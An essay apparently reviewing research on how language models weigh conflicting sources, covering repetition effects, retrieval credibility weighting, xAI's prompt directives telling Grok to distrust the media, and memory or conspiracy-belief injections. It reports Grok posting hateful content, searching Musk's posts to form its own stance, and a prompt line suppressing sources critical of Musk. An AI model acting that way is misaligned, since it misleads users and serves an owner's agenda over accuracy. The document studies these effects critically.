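Real outlets have reputations and political leanings, so it is hard to tell what a model is responding to when it favours one. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, avoided this problem by inventing both the facts and the sources. From 373 fictional people, buildings, companies and other entities, they made 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail, such as a person's date of birth. They attributed each table to a made-up government agency, newspaper, social media user or private individual. Thirteen open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, then answered a multiple-choice question about the disputed detail, which they could not have learned in training.

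The researchers measured a model's preference for a source by how much its answer changed when they added the names:

source preference = probability of answer A with sources named − probability of answer A with no sources named

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source. If this rises to 65% when a government agency supports A and a social media user supports B, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. Every pair appeared in both orders, because models also tend to favour an answer because of its position.

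All 13 models preferred information with a named source to information marked as having none. Overall, they ranked government agencies first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 placed both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. The models also preferred newspapers with a larger circulation and users with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Most models seldom used the option to say the question had no answer, although they had no good way to resolve the conflict.

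Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. The answers usually favoured the same source as the models' behaviour did, but in 38 of 195 comparisons they significantly favoured the other one. A model's answers about a source's credibility are therefore an imperfect guide to how it will use that source.

Distrust directives are most likely to name "official bodies" and "the media", the sources these models favour most by default. If a directive against both worked fully, the model would be left with the sources it otherwise ranks last.

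### Repetition can outweigh the source

The same study tested whether this ranking survives when a less trusted source has more text on its side. A government agency supported one answer and social media users supported the other, in three arrangements:

| Support for the social media answer | Average change in preference | Answer the models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with an identical table | 33.9 points | Social media |
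| Two users named above a single table | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 points | Social media |

Duplicating a table had a large effect even though it added no evidence, while naming a second user had only a small effect. Prompting the models to assess credibility and disregard simple repetition helped, but in most cases it did not restore the original ranking.

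Schuster and colleagues therefore proposed a fine-tuning method. It uses two copies of a model: a teacher, which stays fixed, and a student, which they train. The teacher sees each conflict without repetition. The student sees it both with and without repetition, and training reduces this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(teacher, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher, student with repetition)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student's ordinary preferences close to the teacher's. The second term trains the student to answer as if the duplicate were not there.

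They applied the method to a 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, using only newspapers and private individuals as sources in training. They then tested it on government agencies and social media users, with a prompt to consider credibility. The effect of repetition fell from 33.2 to 7.2 points. When an agency conflicted with a table that had no source, the repetition effect fell from 45.9 to about 9.6 points, while the underlying preference for the agency fell from 29.6 to 21.5. This is a promising result for one small model choosing between tables. However, the method preserves the model's original preferences, including any unjustified ones.

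Repetition has a similar effect with news reports. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) gave models false claims about invented people, supported by either one report or identical reports from several invented outlets. Phi4, a 14-billion-parameter model, accepted 21% of the false claims when they were supported by one report and 90% when they were supported by three. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

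The researchers then added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story. With three copies, phi4 still accepted 82% of the false claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted none. Gemini overcorrected, since three copies of a report are worth as much as one, and it had accepted 64% of the claims when given a single report. The models accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates throughout, so the note made Gemini more sceptical but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Part of this comes from forcing a choice between true and false. When Gemini could also answer "unsure", it did so for every claim that came with the note.

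Duplicated evidence is harder to detect when it has been reworded. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) reports how often one Gemini 2.5 model changed its initial answer after reading documents that contradicted it. The model changed its answer 63.7% of the time when the documents contained distinct evidence, and 75.6% of the time when they rephrased the same evidence. Copying is common in news, where Metales and colleagues found a near-copy from another outlet for 18.9% of 200,000 articles. Alternative websites can copy one another as wire agencies' clients do, so a model that discounts the press may end up relying on a different set of duplicates.

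### Whether arguments change a model's position

The experiments with invented facts leave out the argument a document makes, which is a major influence on real answers. Triedman and Shmatikov review earlier work on this. In 2024, Wan and colleagues compared pieces of evidence in pairs and found that relevance to the question did most to make evidence persuasive to a model. Su and colleagues found that same year that models were highly receptive to outside evidence and preferred evidence that agreed with what they had already learned.

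Triedman and Shmatikov object that the wording of questions in earlier studies could push a model towards one side. They wrote neutral questions about 107 debated issues and supplied arguments from the Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website. Five models answered all the questions, and four more answered the ten most divisive. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether historic statues should come down when it was given no arguments. It always said yes after reading only arguments in favour, and said no 97% of the time after reading only arguments against.

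A single dissenting document can change a model's position. When Llama 3.1 405B read only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, it always took a negative view. After the researchers added one argument in favour, it did so only 6.7% of the time. The researchers tested models from 2024 and 2025 and did not vary who was making the arguments. Still, the result suggests that a directive could change a model's position on an issue just by changing which articles it reads, even without any contrarian reasoning.

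On a few issues, one-sided arguments had the opposite effect. Llama 3.1 8B became about 12 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after reading only arguments against it. The model had been given no reason to distrust the source, even though the shift looks like reversal.

### A reliability weight in the ranking

Instead of telling the model whom to distrust, developers can change which documents it receives. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon give each type of source a fixed weight, which they call a reliability prior, and multiply:

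score = similarity to the query × reliability of the source type

They set the weights by judgement. Peer-reviewed work gets 0.95, government 0.90, established news 0.75, blogs 0.50 and AI-generated text 0.30. Suppose a user asks whether a flu vaccine can cause flu, and the search finds five documents with these made-up similarities:

| Document | Similarity | Weight | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated post | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
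| Pharmacist's blog | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Newspaper article | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Government page | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Peer-reviewed study | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.57 |

If the system passes three documents to the model, ranking by similarity alone selects the AI-generated post, the blog and the newspaper article. Weighting the scores by source instead selects the government page, the newspaper article and the study. Setting the weight of newspapers to zero, the numerical equivalent of ignoring the press, would replace the newspaper article with the blog, because the system still passes three documents and the blog has the next-highest score.

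The method fails badly when a label is wrong. If the AI-generated post were falsely labeled "government", it would score 0.81 and rank first. A good document from a poor source also has little chance of ranking highly. Even with a perfect similarity of 1, the pharmacist's blog would score only 0.50 and miss the top three, however accurate it was.

Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon tested the method with ten queries on a collection of 120 health documents. Ten of the documents, all from low-weighted source types, contained false or misleading medical claims. The weights raised the share of relevant documents in the top five from 48% to 72%. "Relevant" means on the right topic, so this doesn't show that the resulting answers would be more accurate.

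The share of misleading documents in the top five fell only from 32% to 28%, and for two queries it rose from 20% to 40%. The researchers suggest that the weights sometimes pushed out harmless documents from low-rated sources and let misleading ones move up. Misleading documents with false labels were harder to suppress. Because there were so few queries, the researchers ran no significance tests and call the results exploratory.

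### Estimating credibility from agreement

Fixed weights require someone to rate every type of source. Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, instead estimate credibility from how closely the retrieved documents agree. They assume that an ideal, fully accurate document exists and that reliable documents resemble it, and therefore also resemble one another. If d₁₂ is the distance in meaning between documents 1 and 2, then:

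distance of document 1 from the ideal = ½ × (d₁₂ + d₁₃ − d₂₃)

A document's credibility score is 1 divided by its estimated distance from the ideal. Suppose documents 1 and 2 are at a distance of 2 from each other, and document 3 is at a distance of 6 from both. Their estimated distances from the ideal are 1, 1 and 5, so their credibility scores are 1, 1 and 0.2.

This works well if document 3 is unreliable. But if documents 1 and 2 are reworded copies of the same false story, the only accurate document gets the lowest score. Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half of the documents are unreliable, though they argue that this is rare. One advantage is that the method ignores publishers' names, so a good article on a poor website isn't scored lower if other documents agree with it, and a false label has no effect.

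Adding the scores to the prompt mostly improved accuracy. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 43% to 50% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents. Gemma 7B's accuracy fell from about 27% to 23% on the same questions but rose from 49% to 70% on another set.

### Training a model to use credibility labels

A system can also keep every document and label each one's credibility. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that models of the time made limited use of such labels. They fine-tuned models on questions with labelled documents and explanations of the correct answer that took the labels into account. One test was a news quiz with four answer options per question, and three of every four articles given to the model were fake. Mistral 7B answered 20% of the questions correctly without labels, 32% with labels in the prompt and 61% after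 the fine-tuning.

The models were trained only with labels for how relevant a document was to the question, but they also used labels based on date and source. Newer models may need less help using such information. In the experiment by Metales and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted only 1% of the false claims when a table listed the same wire story as the origin of every report, although the prompt gave no instructions for using the table.

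A model that relies on credibility labels depends on their accuracy. On one set of difficult questions, a trained model with 7 billion parameters scored 34% with automatically generated labels and 63% with perfect ones. Discarding low-credibility documents can make labelling errors more harmful, because the model never sees useful documents that were mislabelled. On the fake-news quiz, the untrained Mistral model scored 22% when the system discarded these documents and 32% when it kept and labelled them. But on questions about recent events, where many of the poor documents were out of date, discarding them gave the higher score, 80% against 68%. Pan and colleagues emphasise the risk of losing useful information, but their results suggest that this risk depends on why a document has a low rating.

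None of this fully solves the problem of true statements in unreliable documents. In *ReliableRAG*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026) break documents into single statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object, and have a language model rate the credibility of each statement. The method can then keep a correct date from a poor website while rejecting its false death toll. The researchers report better answers than existing methods gave on three sets of questions with planted misinformation. The approach is probably weakest for recent events, because the rating model may have no independent knowledge of them.

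Asking a model to judge whole documents can also do very little to improve its answers. *ConflictScore* (2026), a measure of how models handle conflicting evidence, normally treats all documents equally. When its developers had a model assess each document's trustworthiness before rewriting its answers, the score on a test of truthfulness rose only from 85.03 to 85.19.

### Curated collections and open web search

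Instead of rating each source, an organisation can also limit the system to documents it has already approved. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* tested this on an Icelandic public service that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's August 2026 referendum on resuming accession talks. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from an archive of articles by experts and once by searching the web. Five reviewers with a background in European affairs assessed many of the answers.

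The model answered the question in 91.5% of the evaluations when it used web search, compared with 48.5% when it used an archive that had not been updated since 2013. When the archive lacked the information, the model usually said so. Reviewers objected to at least one source in 35% of the web answers, usually because they considered it untrustworthy. They objected in 6% of the archive answers, but the two rates are not comparable because reviewers could object to archive articles only for being out of date.

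When the archive did cover a question, its answers were about as accurate as the web answers, and reviewers more often judged them nearly ready to publish. The reviewers also found that web answers with untrustworthy or irrelevant sources read about as well as the others, so users would have trouble spotting the bad sources. Curation can leave out good sources too, and it gives whoever maintains the list considerable editorial power.

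Small technical changes also affected which sources the model cited. The service's web search never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source. In another run a few days apart, with nearly the same prompt but a different output format, the model cited RÚV 50 times. Researchers testing a distrust directive therefore need to keep the rest of the system fixed, or they may mistake such a shift for an effect of the directive.

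### Graded weights compared with a blanket instruction

A developer can lower one newspaper's numerical weight from 0.75 to 0.60, leave the others alone and check which documents drop out. The strength of a verbal instruction is harder to predict because it depends on the model. In the study by Metales and colleagues, the note about reprints had almost no effect on phi4 but made Gemini 2.5 Pro reject or doubt every claim. "Assume the media are biased" is vaguer than that note, so its strength is likely to be at least as hard to predict.

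Ranking weights may cause less spillover than verbal directives, but none of these studies compared the two directly. A ranking weight changes which documents the model reads without adding a statement about the press to its input. Those documents can still affect its answers, as the arguments about statues did. A verbal directive can also affect which documents the model reads if the model runs its own searches, and it stays in the input even when the user asks about something unrelated and the system retrieves nothing.

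An instruction has one potential advantage over a ranking system that drops articles from distrusted sources, which is that the model still sees the article. It might notice that an article from a distrusted newspaper links to a court record, and rely on the article anyway. The results from Schuster and colleagues and from Khan and colleagues give little reason to expect such careful judgement from the models they tested, but most of those models were small, and the newest ones may do better.

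## What happened when Grok was told to distrust the media

Between February and July 2025, xAI repeatedly told Grok to discount some class of sources. Grok is both a chat assistant and a bot that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, and the two have separate prompts. Many of these prompts are public, so the case is unusually well documented, but it is weak evidence about the effects of distrust directives because xAI usually changed several lines of a prompt at once.

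### The instructions and xAI's reasons for them

The first directive came to light in February 2025. VentureBeat reported that the prompt for Grok 3, then xAI's newest model, contained the instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, blamed a new employee who "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" and had not asked for confirmation. Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* reproduces a post in which Babuschkin added that the employee had thought the change would help, and that xAI left its prompts open so that users could see what it asked Grok to do.

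This directive selects sources by what they conclude. Grok can use a newspaper until it reports that Musk spread a false claim, and then Grok has to ignore it. No track record could justify such a rule, and a model that followed it would read only evidence in the two men's favour. Even so, the user who published the prompt got Grok 3 to criticise both men for what they post. The directive could keep articles out of an answer, but it presumably did not change what Grok 3 had learned in training.

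The second directive became public in May. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, an employee had added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to Grok's prompt, and Grok repeated it in public until xAI disabled it. Many of the replies containing the warning went to people who had not asked about South Africa. One added line can therefore affect unrelated conversations, although this line introduced a topic and did not concern trust in sources.

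xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The published text described Grok as "extremely skeptical" and told it not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", as the news article *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported. Taken literally, this asks for very little, since no model should defer blindly to anyone. But it singles out mainstream sources, and "authority" is a wider class than the press. It could include a court, a health ministry or a scientific academy.

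The July directives followed a complaint from Musk. In June, Grok wrote on X that violence by right-wing Americans "tends to be more deadly", a claim that several studies support. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. On 6 July, xAI added several lines to Grok's published prompts, according to *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*. They included instructions to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided Grok could substantiate them. Quiroz-Gutierrez found it unclear whether Musk was driving the changes.

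The prompt for Grok 4, which xAI released that week, also included the line about distrusting the media. According to The Decoder, it appeared with an instruction to search for sources representing all sides of a controversy. In that context, the line reads like ordinary advice to someone collecting opinions. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a study of how to detect changes to a prompt, used the Grok 4 prompt as its neutral baseline.

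On 11 July xAI gave the public version of Grok on X a stronger instruction, to "not blindly trust secondary sources like the mainstream media". This instruction no longer included the word "subjective", so it applied to a wire report of an earthquake as well as an opinion column. xAI dropped this prompt four days later and restored an earlier one. Meanwhile, the Grok 4 prompt became more even-handed. In a user's copy dated 13 July, *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), the line about subjective viewpoints covers "media and X users", so Grok was also supposed to distrust opinions on Musk's own platform.

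The last directive concerned Grok itself, and xAI explained it in more detail than the others. According to the company's account, quoted by Willison (2025) in *xAI*, Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one it searched the internet and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added a line saying that "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted" for questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, and that Grok should rely on its own knowledge and values and avoid searching. The company later added "even when asked".

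This directive was the best justified of the set, because it named a topic and responded to an error that xAI had observed, but it covers too much. For example, a user who asks whether Grok praised Hitler in July 2025 is asking about Grok's behaviour, and newspapers are the obvious place to look for the answer.

### What the prompts contain now

Outsiders can't tell which of these lines remain in use. xAI, now called SpaceXAI on its GitHub page, last updated its public collection of Grok prompts on 18 November 2025, though it was still updating other projects there in September 2026. Copies of the prompt for Grok 4.1, a model from late 2025, include the line about subjective media viewpoints. The evidence for newer models is only indirect. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) reports that a request to Grok 4.7 carried about 1,240 extra tokens, or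 fragments of text, that the researchers could neither see nor remove. These may be instructions, which could include some about the media.

### What caused the "MechaHitler" posts

On 8 July 2025, two days after the new lines about media bias and political incorrectness appeared, the bot on X praised Hitler, made antisemitic remarks and called itself MechaHitler. The timing made those lines seem a likely cause. Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* reported that xAI then deleted the "politically incorrect" line, which some people online treated as proof that the line was responsible.

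Solomon Messing, a research professor at New York University who once worked at Twitter, told Engadget that a change in training was a more likely cause than a system prompt. He argued that a company should prevent hate speech through training or a separate detection model, rather than rely on a single line in the prompt. Musk suggested instead that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", meaning that users had baited it. Messing thought this was partly right but did not explain all of the posts.

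xAI then published its own diagnosis, which Willison (2025) quotes. After "multiple ablations and experiments", the company blamed three lines. The first described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and to reflect them in its answer. The third told it to reply "just like a human, keep it engaging". According to xAI, these lines led Grok to put engaging the user above its core values and to reinforce leanings that users had already shown, including hate speech earlier in the same thread.

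An ablation removes one part of a system, leaves everything else in place and repeats the test. Suppose that under the full prompt Grok gives hateful replies to 40 of 100 test posts. If removing the line about tone cuts that to 5, the line contributes a great deal. If removing the line about the media leaves the number at 40, that line makes no difference while the other lines are present, though it could still matter in a different prompt. If either of two lines is enough to produce hateful replies, removing them one at a time will make both look harmless, because the other line remains.

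xAI's explanation is plausible as a mechanism. A bot that has to match the tone of a hateful thread will tend to write something hateful, much as the models in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* behaved worse when they had to continue harmful examples. Grok 4 also offers a rough comparison. Its prompt contained both the media line and the "politically incorrect" line, yet the faults that xAI reported in it were the surname answer and the searches for Musk's opinions. The two published lines were therefore probably not enough to produce the outburst by themselves, though Grok 4 was a different model and did not have the same job as the bot on X.

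Outsiders could not repeat the ablations. Willison notes that the line about offending people is missing from the history of Grok's published prompts, which xAI updated by hand, so anyone searching that history could not find the line or tell when xAI had added it. The statement also included no test posts, no counts of hateful replies and no result for the media line. xAI had an interest in this explanation, since deleting a few sentences is much easier than retraining a model. There is little evidence against the media line besides its date, but ruling it out depends on tests that only xAI has seen.

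404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* describes a persona whose prompt explicitly told it to convince users of conspiracy theories, such as one about "a secret global cabal" that controls the world. This can also make Grok's conspiratorial answers hard to attribute, because the prompt alone would explain that persona's answers, without any spillover from distrust of the press.

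### The New York Times test

The New York Times ran the most systematic test of the prompts. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used the API, which lets programmers send requests directly to a model, and added the system prompts xAI had used at different dates to approximate older versions of Grok.

One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the prompt of 16 May, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics". Under the prompt of 6 July, it took a side, answering that data and analysis suggested more violent incidents on the left. This answer does not strictly contradict the June post that had annoyed Musk, because the answer was about the number of incidents and the post was about how deadly they were.

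By 11 July the updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the 41 questions, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third of the answers had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to a Times passage quoted by FlowingData, a data and charts blog. That leaves only a handful unchanged. The Times also tested "Unprompted Grok", a version for businesses that runs without these editorial instructions. Its answers were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

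This is good evidence that the prompts as a whole changed Grok's political answers. The reporters varied the prompt and asked the same questions each time, so the result does not depend on which screenshots users chose to share. The result also counts against the simplest account of contrarianism. If Grok had adopted the opposite of whatever a liberal press would say, its answers on abortion should have moved right as well.

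The test is less useful for judging whether Grok reasoned worse. Most questions about ideology have no correct answer, so a shift to the right or left is not evidence that Grok became less accurate, less well calibrated or more likely to believe in hidden plots. The reporters may also have been missing part of the real prompts. If they copied them from GitHub, they didn't have the line about offending people.

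The larger problem is that several instructions in the prompts changed at once. To separate the effect of the media line from that of the "politically incorrect" line, someone would have to ask the same questions under four prompts, which would contain both lines, only the first, only the second, or neither. The table gives invented counts of answers that shift to the political right in three hypothetical cases.

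| Lines in the prompt | Media line responsible | "Politically incorrect" line responsible | Only the combination responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Media line alone | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| "Politically incorrect" line alone | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Both | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Comparing an old prompt with a new one gives only the first and last rows, which are identical in all three cases. The real prompts had many more than two lines, so the problem is worse in practice.

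The prompt of 11 July comes closest to separating the effect of the media instruction from that of the permission to be politically incorrect. By then xAI had withdrawn the permission and strengthened the media instruction, and The Decoder reports that the shift to the right sped up. On 8 July Grok put the number of genders at "potentially infinite". Under the 11 July prompt it dismissed that idea as "subjective fluff" and gave the number as two. The question isn't about the media, so if the distrust directive caused the change, its effect spread beyond its subject. But the same update told Grok to act more independently, which a model could easily interpret as encouragement to reject conventional opinion. The Times did not test any prompt that contained the distrust directive by itself.

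### Searches for Musk's opinions

Grok 4's tendency to look up Musk's opinions at first looks like a clear case of substitution. Several users, including Willison, reproduced the behaviour. When a user asked it to say in one word whom it supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict, Grok 4 searched X for Musk's posts containing "Israel", "Palestine", "Gaza" or "Hamas", and cited his position in its reasoning log.

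The wording of the question made a large difference. When a user asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, Grok 4 gave a longer answer that drew on a range of sources and included tables of arguments for and against. The directive to distrust the media was in the prompt both times, so it cannot explain the difference. Only the question about whom Grok supported asked for the model's own view, which fits xAI's explanation that the model was trying to align itself with its company. The directive might still have contributed to that behavior by making newspapers a less attractive source. A researcher could have checked this by deleting the directive and asking again, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

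xAI's response also suggests that it looked for the cause in training. On 13 July a developer's comment in the prompt described the behaviour as not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and announced a fix to the underlying model. Two days later the company added the line "Responses must stem from your independent analysis", and ruled out relying on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

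Within a few days, xAI had told Grok 4 to be suspicious of opinions from the media and X users, to ignore outside accounts of itself, and to set aside its makers' beliefs. To answer questions about its own views, Grok was left mainly with what it had learned in training, much of which probably came from the same kinds of newspapers and posts.

### Grokipedia and its sources

Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Grok writes, gives researchers far more citations to examine than chatbot logs do. xAI launched it on 27 October 2025 as an alternative to Wikipedia, which Musk had called an "extension of legacy media propaganda". Grokipedia cites the press less than Wikipedia does.

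Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, collected 883,858 articles, almost all of Grokipedia, within three days of its launch. They compared its citations with Wikipedia's, using a list of 880 websites that Wikipedia's editors have rated for reliability. Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert (2026), in *Epistemic Substitution*, matched 1,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently revised articles with their Grokipedia counterparts in September 2026 and used a language model to sort nearly 600,000 citations into eight types.

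| Measure | Study | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sites | Triedman and Mantzarlis | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sites | Triedman and Mantzarlis | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Articles citing a blacklisted site | Triedman and Mantzarlis | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| Citations to news reporting | Mehdizadeh and colleagues | 43.5% | 30.9% |
| Citations to academic work | Mehdizadeh and colleagues | about 27% | about 10% |

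Other kinds of source filled the gap. In the 2026 sample, the share of Grokipedia's sources that were user-generated content, such as social media posts and personal blogs, was 4.9 times Wikipedia's. The share that were reports from think tanks and other non-profit groups was 2.7 times Wikipedia's. At launch, Grokipedia cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy website InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. These are tiny numbers for an encyclopedia of that size, but they show that Grokipedia had no effective minimum standard for its sources.

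The reliability ratings come from Wikipedia's editors, so Wikipedia does well by them. Triedman and Mantzarlis therefore repeated the comparison with outside ratings and got a similar result. High-scoring sites received 27.4% of Wikipedia's citations and 21.3% of Grokipedia's. Triedman disclosed part-time contract work for Wikimedia Enterprise. The later study's categories describe types of source, not their quality. Mehdizadeh and colleagues also advise caution about the boundary between news and opinion, where their human coders often disagreed.

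The two studies appear to conflict on academic sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 19 academic websites among Grokipedia's 100 most-cited sites and only two among Wikipedia's, while Mehdizadeh and colleagues found that academic work made up a much smaller share of Grokipedia's citations than of Wikipedia's. The results probably differ mainly because the first study counted websites and the second classified the works cited. About a tenth of Wikipedia's citations in the 2026 sample link to books on Google Books or the Internet Archive, and a count of websites misses the scholarship in those books. The studies also sampled different articles at different times.

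The instructions behind Grokipedia are unknown, so this source mix can't be attributed to a directive to distrust the media. Musk's remark about Wikipedia explains a motive for the project, but it was not an instruction to the model. The pattern also fits such a directive poorly. Distrust of the press should have reduced news the most, but the share of news is about 29% lower than Wikipedia's, while the share of academic work is about 63% lower. A simpler possible explanation is that a system collecting sources from the web finds free pages more easily than printed books. Researchers could test this by having another model, or Grok with a neutral prompt, write articles on the same topics.

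Grokipedia is another place to look for Musk's influence. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compared biographies of Democratic and Republican politicians on Grokipedia and Wikipedia in February and November 2026. A text classifier estimated whether each sentence read as if its author supported conservatives or liberals. In February, 89% of the Republican biographies leaned further right on Grokipedia than on Wikipedia, compared with 53% of the Democratic ones.

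Ideology mattered more than party. Koch and Posztos scored the ideology of 1,022 of the politicians from their votes in Congress. Biographies of more conservative politicians read as more conservative on both sites, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia as on Wikipedia. Compared with Wikipedia, Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left, and those of the most conservative read as further right. Koch and Posztos suggest that the model may write about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters, though their classifier cannot distinguish taking a side from describing someone's positions.

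The researchers also checked Grokipedia for favouritism. Biographies of 27 Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent at least $100,000 shifted right by 0.172 on their scale, compared with 0.156 for 31 Republicans in similarly contested races without its money. The difference was not statistically significant. If Musk's preferences had replaced the press's judgement in Grokipedia, these biographies are one of the likelier places where that would show.

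## Experiments that put distrust into a model's prompt or memory

xAI changed several lines of Grok's prompts at once, so outsiders could not tell what the line about the media did. A controlled experiment changes one thing and keeps the rest fixed. Hagar did this with a stored memory about distrust of the media, and Corso and colleagues did it with a list of conspiracy beliefs in the system prompt. In both experiments the models' answers changed in ways that the added text had not asked for. There are several possible reasons for this, and each would call for a different remedy.

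### A memory about the media

Hagar ran the memory experiment with TRACE, a software package for testing AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search. TRACE lets a researcher change an agent's memories, tools or system prompt one at a time and keep a record of everything the model received.

Three OpenAI models (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6 Astra) and three Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and Sonnet 5.5) answered five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The questions were what the elections would lead to, whether fraud was likely to help decide them, how voters could stay informed, whether recent stories might affect the candidate Abdul El-Sayed, and which party would win the Senate.

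For each question, the search tool returned the same ten articles every time. Three came from left-leaning publishers, three from centrist publishers and three from right-leaning ones. The tenth made a false or unsupported claim. In the set about the Senate, for example, it alleged that fabricated mail ballots had changed the results in Nevada. The models saw each article's title, web address and first 40 words, and they could open the full text.

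Each model answered with no memory and with each of nine memories. One was the memory about media distrust and the user's election theory. Five others described the user as a Republican, a Democrat, a college professor, a real estate broker or the owner of a houseplant. The last three named a left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning publisher that the user liked to read. Ten repetitions of every combination produced 3,000 answers.

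To measure political balance, Hagar used the first three articles that each answer cited:

balance = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) ÷ number of articles counted

An answer that cites two left-leaning articles and a centrist one scores −0.67. Replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one brings the score to 0. The table gives the average change across the six models, compared with no memory.

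| Memory about the user | Change in balance |
|---|---|
| Identifies as a Republican | +0.125 |
| Distrusts the mainstream media and has a theory about the election | +0.123 |
| Keeps a houseplant | +0.013 |
| Works as a real estate broker | −0.03 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | −0.035 |
| Works as a college professor | −0.04 |

Only the first two changes were statistically significant. Each is equivalent to replacing a left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in about one in five answers. All six models leaned somewhat left without a memory, so on average the distrust memory brought their citations closer to an even balance. The score therefore can't show whether the answers became better or worse.

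The distrust memory did not mention a party, but the models may have taken distrust of the media as a sign of conservative politics. They may instead have read "mainstream" literally and treated the right-leaning publishers as less mainstream, which would be a fairly ordinary way to use the memory.

Results for single models are too noisy to settle this. Sonnet 5.5 moved right for a Republican user and slightly left for a user who distrusted the media, but neither change was significant after correction for multiple tests. Opus 5.5 moved right by 0.17 with the distrust memory, but also by 0.13 with the houseplant memory, so much of its shift may have had nothing to do with distrust.

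### Citations of the false articles

Using false articles more readily might be a sign of worse reasoning, though a rightward shift in citations isn't. Hagar counted how often each model cited the false article anywhere in its answer.

| Model | No memory | Distrust memory |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 24% | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 6% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 26% | 20% |
| The three OpenAI models | 0% | 0% |

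The average rise was 6.3 points, but only the change in Opus 5.5 was significant by itself. Part of the gap between the two companies' models may come from how many articles they cite. The Claude models cited six or seven of the ten articles in a typical answer, while the OpenAI models cited about three, so a Claude model had more chances to include the false one. The memory did not make any model more likely to cite the false article first. Almost all of the increase came from citations after the third.

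This result is weaker than the shift in political balance. It was no longer statistically significant when Hagar left out either the question about the elections' consequences or the one about staying informed. Under a second statistical method, the estimated rise among the Claude models was 6.5 points, with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 13.8, which includes zero.

The count also includes citations that criticise the article. A user who suspects the midterms are rigged might benefit from an answer that raises a false claim about ballots and corrects it. If Opus 5.5 was doing that, the rise from 24% to 54% would be an improvement. To find out, someone would have to read the answers and record whether each one endorsed, reported or rebutted the claim.

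The user's theory about the election could also have made articles about plots seem relevant, even without the distrust. A follow-up could test the memory's two sentences separately, since either could plausibly have caused the rise in citations of false articles. An inference about the user's party probably doesn't explain the rise, because the Republican memory shifted the political balance just as far without detectably raising those citations.

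### A list of conspiracy beliefs

Corso and colleagues took their conspiracy statements from four psychological questionnaires that measure a general readiness to believe in conspiracies. After removing duplicates, they sorted the remaining 126 statements into five themes: nothing happens by coincidence, secret groups hold power, scientists and technology deserve mistrust, the truth is hidden from the public, and governments conceal UFOs or aliens.

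The system prompt listed statements from one theme, such as "The public is misled in order to hide great evil," under the heading "Beliefs". The models, which had 24 to 32 billion parameters, then rated statements from all five themes. When the prompt and the test used the same theme, 80% of that theme's statements went into the prompt and the other 20% into the test.

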